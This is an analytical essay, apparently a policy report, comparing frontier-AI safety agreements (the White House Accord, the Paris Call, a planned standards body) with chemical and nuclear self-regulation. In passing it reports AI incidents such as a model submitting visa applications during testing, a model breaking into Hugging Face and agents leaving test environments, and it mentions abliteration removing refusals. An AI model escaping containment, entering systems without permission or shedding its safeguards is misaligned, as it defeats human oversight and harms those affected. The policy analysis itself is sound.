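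A public standard would answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, and a company could not escape a fine by resigning its membership. It would also avoid most competition law problems, because each company would be obeying the state instead of an agreement with its rivals. But the recommendations are not yet law. Hassabis's argument for a specialist body also applies, since tests may need updating every few months and legislatures rarely work that quickly. California could address this by setting the required level of safety in law and letting a technical body update the tests. SAFA could be that body if the state approved its tests and could reject weak ones.

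Congress may take the decision away from California. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to report incidents, plan for severe risks and accept review by independent verification organisations. The bill would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

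California has already passed laws that provide for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. SAFA, California and the federal government could therefore each keep their own list of approved auditors. A developer might pay for an audit that satisfied SAFA and then have to repeat it for the state. If all three accepted the same auditor qualifications, developers would avoid this expense, but the qualifications would have to satisfy the strictest of the three.

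### The position in December 2026

In September, the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in early autumn, but this is unconfirmed and hard to reconcile with The Information's report of 24 September that the working group was still discussing who should lead the organisation. As of early December, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a list of members or a common threshold.

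The government has meanwhile continued with a separate arrangement, the White House Accord. On 3 December officials met its six signatories, who agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the accord, so they may have to choose their auditors before SAFA has decided what qualifies someone as an auditor.

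## The White House Accord and the Paris Call

The six companies that met officials on 3 December had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. On 9 November, ten companies and six governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the Accord. The eight companies that signed only the Paris Call included Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face.

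### Four layers of control

On the day of the Accord, President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence" as the new name for AI wherever the law allows, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses.

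Each company promises four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover areas such as cyber-security, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

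Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump as saying he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but did not ask Congress to do so now.

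The Accord is not legally binding and sets no penalty for breaking it. Companies still have a reason to comply, because a breach might annoy an administration that froze Anthropic's best models overnight in June.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what those controls should do. As with the Seoul thresholds, the invented companies Alder and Birch could set very different limits for the same danger and both pass their audits by following their own rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord includes no common auditor and no single testing method. An audit would still catch a company that wrote a strict rule and then ignored it.

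### Auditors before standards

The Accord had no deadlines for its first two months. CNA (2026) reports that at the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they plan to put their internal controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker commitment on the fourth layer, saying only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance.

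The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether Nvidia has hired an auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to an agreement that remains nonbinding.

The order of the deadlines is awkward, however, because the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. They also lack an agreed way to conduct the audits. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the participants stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing internal safety controls. An auditor hired in December could help write the controls it later assesses, which would make it less independent.

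It is also unclear who counts as an auditor. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the December statement refers to hiring an auditor. METR, which has six employees inside Anthropic, takes no money from AI companies, so Anthropic has not hired it in the usual sense. Anthropic could argue that METR's work meets the deadline anyway, or it could pay another firm.

The signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. This is practical because the Forum already has procedures for complying with competition law. Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. In June, neither Nvidia nor SpaceX was among the Forum's six members, so they would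 have to join it or work with it from outside.

### Why Meta and Nvidia could sign

Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a common standards body, but the Accord doesn't create one. Each company is responsible for "its own technology", picks its own auditor and reports to its own directors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore gain no say over how Meta tests its models. The Accord also doesn't slow development, which matters to a chipmaker like Nvidia. Most of the Accord's duties fall on companies that train and deploy frontier models, which is not Nvidia's main business.

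Zuckerberg presented the terms to reporters at the White House, calling them "a start", and wrote the next day that they were "a significant positive step". This suggests the terms were close to what Meta would have chosen.

Meta accepted an outside auditor under the Accord, although it had refused the European code of practice, which also generally requires outside evaluation. The main difference is that the AI Office can act on a bad result in Europe, while the Accord leaves that to a committee of Meta's own board.

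It is harder to establish what the other companies gave up to include Meta and Nvidia, because only the final wording is public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted much more than the Accord's promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. Accepting so little would have been a large concession if the Accord had replaced their other plans, but all three kept developing a standards body of their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept negotiating with evaluators.

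The choice of the Forum may have mattered more. Meta is a full member of the Forum, while the planned standards body belongs to three of Meta's rivals. If the Forum writes the auditing standards, those three companies will have let Meta help shape rules that their own body was supposed to write. They may have had no alternative, since that body was apparently not yet running.

### What the Paris Call contains

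French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that about 50 people took part in the discussions, including Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft president Brad Smith.

The declaration begins with three goals the participants agreed on: clear and predictable regulation, rigorous standards for evaluating models, and quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The word "verification" appears in the French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), but not in the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The difference has little practical effect, because the signatories did not specify who would verify what.

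The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three commitments. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would cover misuse, such as cyber-attacks and chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over models. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

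The second commitment makes everyone who builds or uses AI responsible according to their role. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support outside evaluation and maintain ways to shut their models down. In return, governments recognise that the law should specify who is liable for large-scale damage, partly to give companies legal certainty.

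The third commitment covers sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warning. Governments also promise secure channels for whistleblowers, a useful concession because employees are often the first to know when a safeguard has failed.

The declaration's strongest wording is a promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. Its requirements vary by country. If Alder's government has recognised no standard, Alder has nothing to comply with. In the European Union, the AI Act already binds it. The clause could become more important if a government recognised a private standard. For example, if Canada recognised the tests of the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, Cohere would already have promised to comply with them, even though its chief executive had accused the leading American laboratories of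 forming a cartel.

The wording on open weights required careful drafting. Signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", or altering the weights so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. The same sentence endorses the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. Anthropic could sign for the warning and Mistral for the endorsement, without either company taking on a duty to release or withhold anything.

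### Who signed and who stayed away

The countries on the first list of signatories, from 9 November, were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil-society signatories were LawZero (represented by Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

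The declaration remained open to new endorsements. A list that the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine states. The list includes no civil-society groups, possibly because its heading covers only heads of state and government and chief executives. It also omits Sakana AI without explanation, although the heading would cover the company's chief executive.

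Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Nvidia and xAI are also missing from both lists. Meta's absence fits its earlier reluctance to accept oversight by regulators. Google's absence is more puzzling because it had already signed the whole European code, which is more demanding and backed by a regulator.

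BetaKit questions how effective the commitments can be without the two countries that lead the AI race, and finds it unclear how anyone will enforce them. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak, and rightly so, because it sets no common limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty. None of the signatories appears to have answered the criticism. They could reply that the declaration relies on the powers of national authorities instead of creating its own. That is fair in Europe, but the companies there already had the duties those authorities enforce.

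### The two agreements clause by clause

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Each company monitors its own models in training and deployment | A common framework, which the signatories have yet to write |
| Incident reporting | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | Signatories see value in sharing information on serious incidents and in exploring a mechanism |
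| Shutdown | No clause, though companies must fix problems | Developers maintain ways to shut down models within their control, including in training and internal use |
| Checking | An outside auditor for every company | Outside evaluation where appropriate, and oversight by national authorities |
| Dates | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |

The Paris Call is broader than the Accord, but its wording gets weaker where it becomes specific. The signatories "commit" in general terms to independent outside evaluation, but developers promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with their existing practices. A company that already allows outsiders two days with a finished model could claim it needs to do nothing more. The Accord's auditor clause has no such exceptions, although it leaves the depth of the audit to the company.

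Neither agreement requires a developer to tell anyone outside the company about an incident within a fixed time. Within three weeks of the Accord, the American government was demanding by directive that developers report incidents, which they had not promised in writing to do. In early October, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the task force's first action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 16 October the task force was telling developers to report incidents and had warned that a failure to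 take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

The Paris Call adds most on shutdown. Its shutdown promise covers training and internal use, and the summer's incidents happened before release. Suppose one of Alder's agents leaves its test environment during a training run. Under the Paris Call, Alder must have a way to stop the agent, but the company has not said when it would do so. The Seoul signatories had said when they would halt work on a model, but not how. Together, the two promises could form a complete rule for a developer that has published a threshold.

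The words "within their control" limit the promise for open-weight developers. Mistral can stop a model on its own computers, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

### Breadth against depth

Negotiators often have to choose between a weak rule that everyone accepts and a strong one that some refuse. Suppose six developers each cause 10 units of expected harm a year, for a total of 60. A weak rule that cuts each signatory's harm by 10% reduces the total to 54 if all six sign. A strong rule that cuts each signatory's harm by 40% reduces the total to 52 even if only two sign.

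The strong rule is slightly better, unless customers move to the four companies outside it. If that raises the outsiders' harm by only 5%, the total rises back to 54 and the advantage disappears. The result also depends on who stays out. If one reckless developer caused half of the total harm, a strong rule without it could reduce harm less than a weak rule that included it.

The two agreements do not fit this choice neatly. More companies signed the Paris Call, but some do not compete at the frontier. Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators and Synthesia for video, so the clauses for developers of frontier models may not apply to them. The Accord has fewer signatories, but they include the leading American developers, among them three that stayed out of the Paris Call. On depth, the Accord has firmer duties to set up procedures, while the Paris Call goes further on shutdown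 and on what the public can see. Neither agreement specifies a test result that would require a developer to hold back a model.

The six companies also added deadlines to the Accord two months after signing it, and none of them left. Starting with a broad, weak agreement and strengthening it later may therefore work. But so far the deadlines cover only forming teams, hiring auditors, writing internal standards and holding meetings. Adding a common threshold would be a harder test of this approach, because any of the six could leave to avoid it.

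On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles that have even less depth. They followed a meeting of AI leaders hosted by King Charles III in Scotland. According to the Associated Press, the principles state that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that humans must always control it, and that developers must address unintended consequences, including possible existential risks. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about how serious those risks are, but both can support human control as an aim until someone proposes a limit that would delay a product or reduce chip sales. Such principles can still give later negotiators a starting point. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in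 November 2027, which will require his government to turn aims like these into duties.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic added by signing both

Most of the Accord required little new work from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both already had safety frameworks and staff who monitored their models. On 12 September, seventeen days before they signed, both had also promised to admit outside evaluators. For OpenAI, the Accord may only have relabelled a programme it had already promised. The auditor clause was probably a larger step for Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had announced no comparable programmes.

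The board committee may be a bigger change for Anthropic. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviews only in certain cases, but the Accord calls for a committee of directors that receives reports and follows up on problems. The committee's effect will depend on whether the directors have the expertise and time to challenge the engineers.

The Paris Call also covered much that the two companies were already doing. They had published reports on their models' abilities and risks, and European law required them to report serious incidents. Both had interrupted training during the summer, so they evidently had some way to stop it. They have now publicly promised to keep that ability and to have a way to stop internal use as well, so outsiders can hold them to that promise if a future model escapes and keeps running.

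The promise to publish evaluation findings in a standard format is probably the largest addition. OpenAI and Anthropic still report their tests in different ways. A common format would help a rival see whether one developer had used an easier test or left out a bad result. The signatories have not set a date for the first publication, and each company can still withhold findings it considers too sensitive.

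## Whether industry agreements last: chemicals and nuclear power

The oldest shared AI commitments date from 2023, and the White House Accord has not yet reached its first deadline. The chemical and nuclear power industries have much longer records. American chemical companies have run a programme called Responsible Care since the late 1980s, and American nuclear operators have accepted inspections by their own institute since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Companies in both industries began to regulate themselves because a disaster at one company had hurt the rest. Both schemes still exist, but that alone does not show that their members kept their promises.

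### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000. The leak soon affected other chemical companies too. A vice-president of Dow Chemical later recalled learning that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer for someone else's accident.

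The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one chemical company and another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care programme and required every member to follow it.

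The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. The codes listed more than 100 management practices. These were activities for companies to carry out, and each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could claim to have complied whether it redesigned a dirty production process or used less paper in its offices. The Seoul signatories later took a similar approach by letting each AI developer choose its own thresholds.

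Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limited the penalties that rivals could impose on one another, so the association relied on advice and on embarrassment at meetings of chief executives.

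### What happened to pollution

Researchers could test Responsible Care because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of a mild solvent. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry, and compared the association's members with chemical companies outside it. Only 130 companies belonged to the association in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

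The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, but members started with higher emissions than similar companies and improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, they found no significant effect of membership. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore hesitated to say that the programme had done harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

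The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not affect emissions at a particular plant. For instance, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join without changing emissions at its Louisiana plant.

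On this basis, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference amounted to roughly four years of progress. The exact figure deserves some caution because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9% in the intensity of air pollution in a few. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

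### What happened to accidents

The same two economists got a different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, a fall of 69.3%. A simpler method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

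Responsible Care probably did prevent accidents, but it is hard to say how many. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year per 100 plants, and non-members had 1.12. The economists explain members' higher rate by saying that companies with more hazardous plants were more likely to join. If the matching estimate is right, members would have had about 2.25 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, so it reduced them by about 30%. The larger estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%.

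### Free riding and the choice to join

A shared reputation tempts companies to free-ride. In an industry of 100 equal companies, a $1 million filter at one company might add $5 million to the value of the industry's reputation, but that company's share of the gain would be only $50,000. Every company would be better off if all of them installed filters, yet each saves money by leaving the job to others. Companies can also free-ride without joining the industry association, since Nash points out that outsiders enjoy many of the same collective benefits as members.

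Preventing accidents is different from cutting pollution because the company that owns the plant gets most of the benefit. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the property damage from an average accident at $26 million. Even on their smaller estimate, the programme would save about $170,000 per plant each year, before counting injuries and lawsuits. Managers can also make a plant safer by paying closer attention to it, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often takes expensive equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the pollutants in the study. So Responsible Care seems to have worked better where following its codes was already in a company's financial interest.

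Free riding explains why members might do nothing extra about pollution, but not why they might do worse than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance. A company with a poor record could answer critics by pointing to the codes, then spend less on cleaning up once the pressure eased. Membership would therefore have appealed most to companies with poor records.

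This self-selection also makes the programme's effect harder to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found signs that companies which struggled to reduce pollution were more likely to join, so comparing members with non-members made Responsible Care look less effective than it was. They corrected for this and still found no average improvement. If careful AI developers are the first to volunteer for a scheme, selection may instead make it look more effective than it is.

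### How investors' confidence recovered

The industry's reputation did improve. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, and measured how each affected the share prices of other chemical companies over the following five days. Before Bhopal, the average accident at one company cost others in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss rose to about 1.1%. After Responsible Care began, the loss was negligible.

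Barnett and King tested whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, and found no good evidence for it. They think openness won back investors' confidence. Members ran thousands of plant tours and explained their safety precautions to local officials, while the association spent millions on advertising. Non-members gained as much protection as members, which is the free riding Nash describes. The result is uncomfortable for AI companies because it means a shared programme can restore investors' confidence without making its members cut pollution any faster than other companies.

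### The move to outside certification

By 2002, only 25% of Responsible Care's content went beyond regulation, down from 87% in 1988, according to Quality Digest. Progress had also levelled off in some areas, and critics were calling for independent oversight. The association's members argued fiercely over whether to let outsiders certify them. The association replaced the old codes with a new management system, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) dates compulsory certification from 2005.

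One study compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after the programme introduced third-party certification, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Critics had treated the lack of outside checks as the programme's main fault. Neither study detected an improvement once checks were added, though the results do not rule out a small one.

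A likely reason is that the auditors examine management systems. According to the American Chemistry Council, they visit headquarters and plants to confirm that a company has a system that drives continual improvement. A company can have an excellent system on paper and still emit more than its neighbours. The auditors AI developers are hiring under the White House Accord will have a similar task, since each company decides what its own controls should achieve.

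More than 250 companies now take part in Responsible Care, and they must renew their certificates every three years. The agreement has lasted well, partly because it has rarely required a company to do anything it would otherwise have refused to do.

### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

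Nuclear operators saw themselves as hostages of each other, and the political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that view. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Investors seem to have agreed, since the accident reduced the value of electricity companies across the country.

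INPO examines how plants operate, using teams that include engineers and managers on loan from other companies' plants. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill inquiry, it inspected 104 reactors belonging to 26 companies every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO keeps each plant's score from the public, but at an annual meeting it shows the chief executives how everyone's plants have done, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose own businesses are at risk.

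A low score can also raise a plant's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account when it sets them. Federal law links operators' finances more directly by requiring every reactor operator to contribute to compensation if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the American inquiry into the oil spill was considering a similar arrangement for offshore drilling, in which insurers and regulators might receive the results of safety evaluations.

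The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with its power to shut plants down. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely had to involve the NRC, but chief executives knew that INPO could do so if they ignored its advice.

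### How strong is the case for INPO?

Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and INPO's leaders told the oil spill inquiry much the same. His detailed case study cannot separate INPO's influence from other changes after 1979, including the NRC's own rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries, almost every company joins a scheme at the same time. Researchers could compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with companies that stayed out, but there are no similar American operators outside INPO. The evidence for INPO is therefore weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care, although it is more favourable.

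The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, doubted that the regulator was as fierce as Rees's image suggests. Its report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO was attacking the NRC, not INPO, and chose its quotations to make a case. Still, a private body backed by a regulator has much less power over its members if the regulator prefers to leave matters to that body. INPO's secrecy makes this hard to judge from outside. Confidential scores probably encourage operators to be frank, but the public can't see whether a low score led to repairs.

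### Comparing the two industries with frontier AI

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares the cost of one company's accident | Other companies, through lost trust and lower share prices | Other operators, through lost trust and compensation payments | Other developers, through closer scrutiny |
| Competition for customers | Strong | Weak when INPO began | Very strong |
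| Who inspects | The company itself, and since 2005 outside auditors | INPO's teams and the NRC | The company, evaluators it invites and, in Europe, the AI Office |
| What happens to a laggard | Advice and embarrassment | A low score that other chief executives see, higher premiums, possible action by the NRC | Bad publicity and, in Europe, possible fines |

OpenAI's 2019 article on cooperation cited the nuclear operators as an example, and AI developers are partly in the same position. After OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the other leading laboratories came under greater scrutiny too. But a business that loses confidence in one developer's model can switch to another's, whereas a household in 1979 could not change its electricity company in response to a reactor accident. An AI accident may therefore also bring rivals new customers.

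Outsiders can tell OpenAI from Anthropic more easily than they could tell 1,500 chemical companies apart, but being well known protects a careful developer's reputation less than one would expect. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more value than the company issuing the recall. AI developers could therefore have a lot to lose from each other's failures, but they have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' compensation fund, which requires operators to help pay for each other's accidents.

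Rivalry between companies is the largest difference between AI and nuclear power. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* doubted that drilling companies could copy INPO exactly, because they had more reason than regulated utilities to worry about competition law and trade secrets. Both worries are at least as strong in AI. An engineer on loan from another power company could suggest a better way to maintain a pump without either company losing customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic discussed barring embedded evaluators from working inside two developers at once. That would protect their secrets, but it would also prevent an evaluator from using a fix learned at one company to correct the same fault at the other. Such a scheme can survive competition once it exists. INPO continued its inspections after many American states began to let customers choose their electricity supplier in the late 1990s.

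AI developers have borrowed from both the chemical and nuclear industries in deciding who inspects them. The Accord's audits resemble those under Responsible Care after 2005. METR's staff inside Anthropic are closer to INPO's teams, although Anthropic invited them and can end their access.

It also matters who writes the rules that inspectors apply. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the oil industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the Institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The government had based its own rules on these standards, so the rules had the same weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, through which the Accord's signatories will coordinate,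 also combines technical work with arguments about regulation, such as when companies should have to report incidents. The planned standards authority could avoid this conflict of interest by leaving lobbying to others.

An AI developer that lags on safety in the United States has less to fear than a nuclear operator that does. Published compliance scores may embarrass it, as meetings of chief executives embarrassed chemical companies, but they don't threaten its right to operate. Washington can stop a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but it had no settled procedure for doing so. That makes the threat less useful for discipline, because developers can only guess which failures would trigger it, whereas reactor operators know which ones could lose them their licence. Europe's AI Office is more like the NRC, though it has had its powers for only four months. According to the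 Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government action. Anthropic and OpenAI face both in some places, but not yet consistently enough to make a penalty in the agreement itself unnecessary.

### Where neither industry is a good guide

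A reactor changes little between inspections, so INPO could visit every two years and ask many of the same questions. AI models change much faster. OpenAI's score on one hacking exercise nearly tripled between August and November 2025. An inspector on INPO's schedule who visited in August 2025 would not return until August 2027, almost a year after OpenAI had announced its first model at the Critical level. The questions also change. In 2023, few evaluators were checking whether hundreds of agents would cooperate in an attack on an outside company. An AI standard therefore needs a way to replace its own tests, and with each replacement developers must bargain again over whom the new test will hurt.

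The lack of an accepted measure of safety may be harder to overcome. Chemical companies had to report pounds of named substances, and nuclear operators can count unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. Even these figures need interpretation. King and Lenox compared ways of weighting chemicals by toxicity and found that one alternative correlated only weakly with their own, but using it did not change their findings. They also warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

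AI developers publish plenty of test results, but they choose different tests, and a model can do well on a test because its developer trained it on similar problems. In the chemical industry, records of emissions and minor accidents are a poor guide to the chance of another Bhopal. Everyday records of AI systems are also a poor guide to rare disasters, and developers disagree about which disasters are plausible at all.

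The toxic-release reports began two years before Responsible Care did, and non-members had to file them too, so researchers had a baseline and a comparison group. An AI standard would need similar data. For example, every developer could report how often its agents left a test environment or entered a system without permission, per million hours of use. Developers would have to agree on what counts as an incident and begin reporting before the standard took effect. If they wait until every leading company has joined, researchers will face the same problem as they do with INPO, and may be unable to tell whether the standard made AI safer, even after decades of cooperation.
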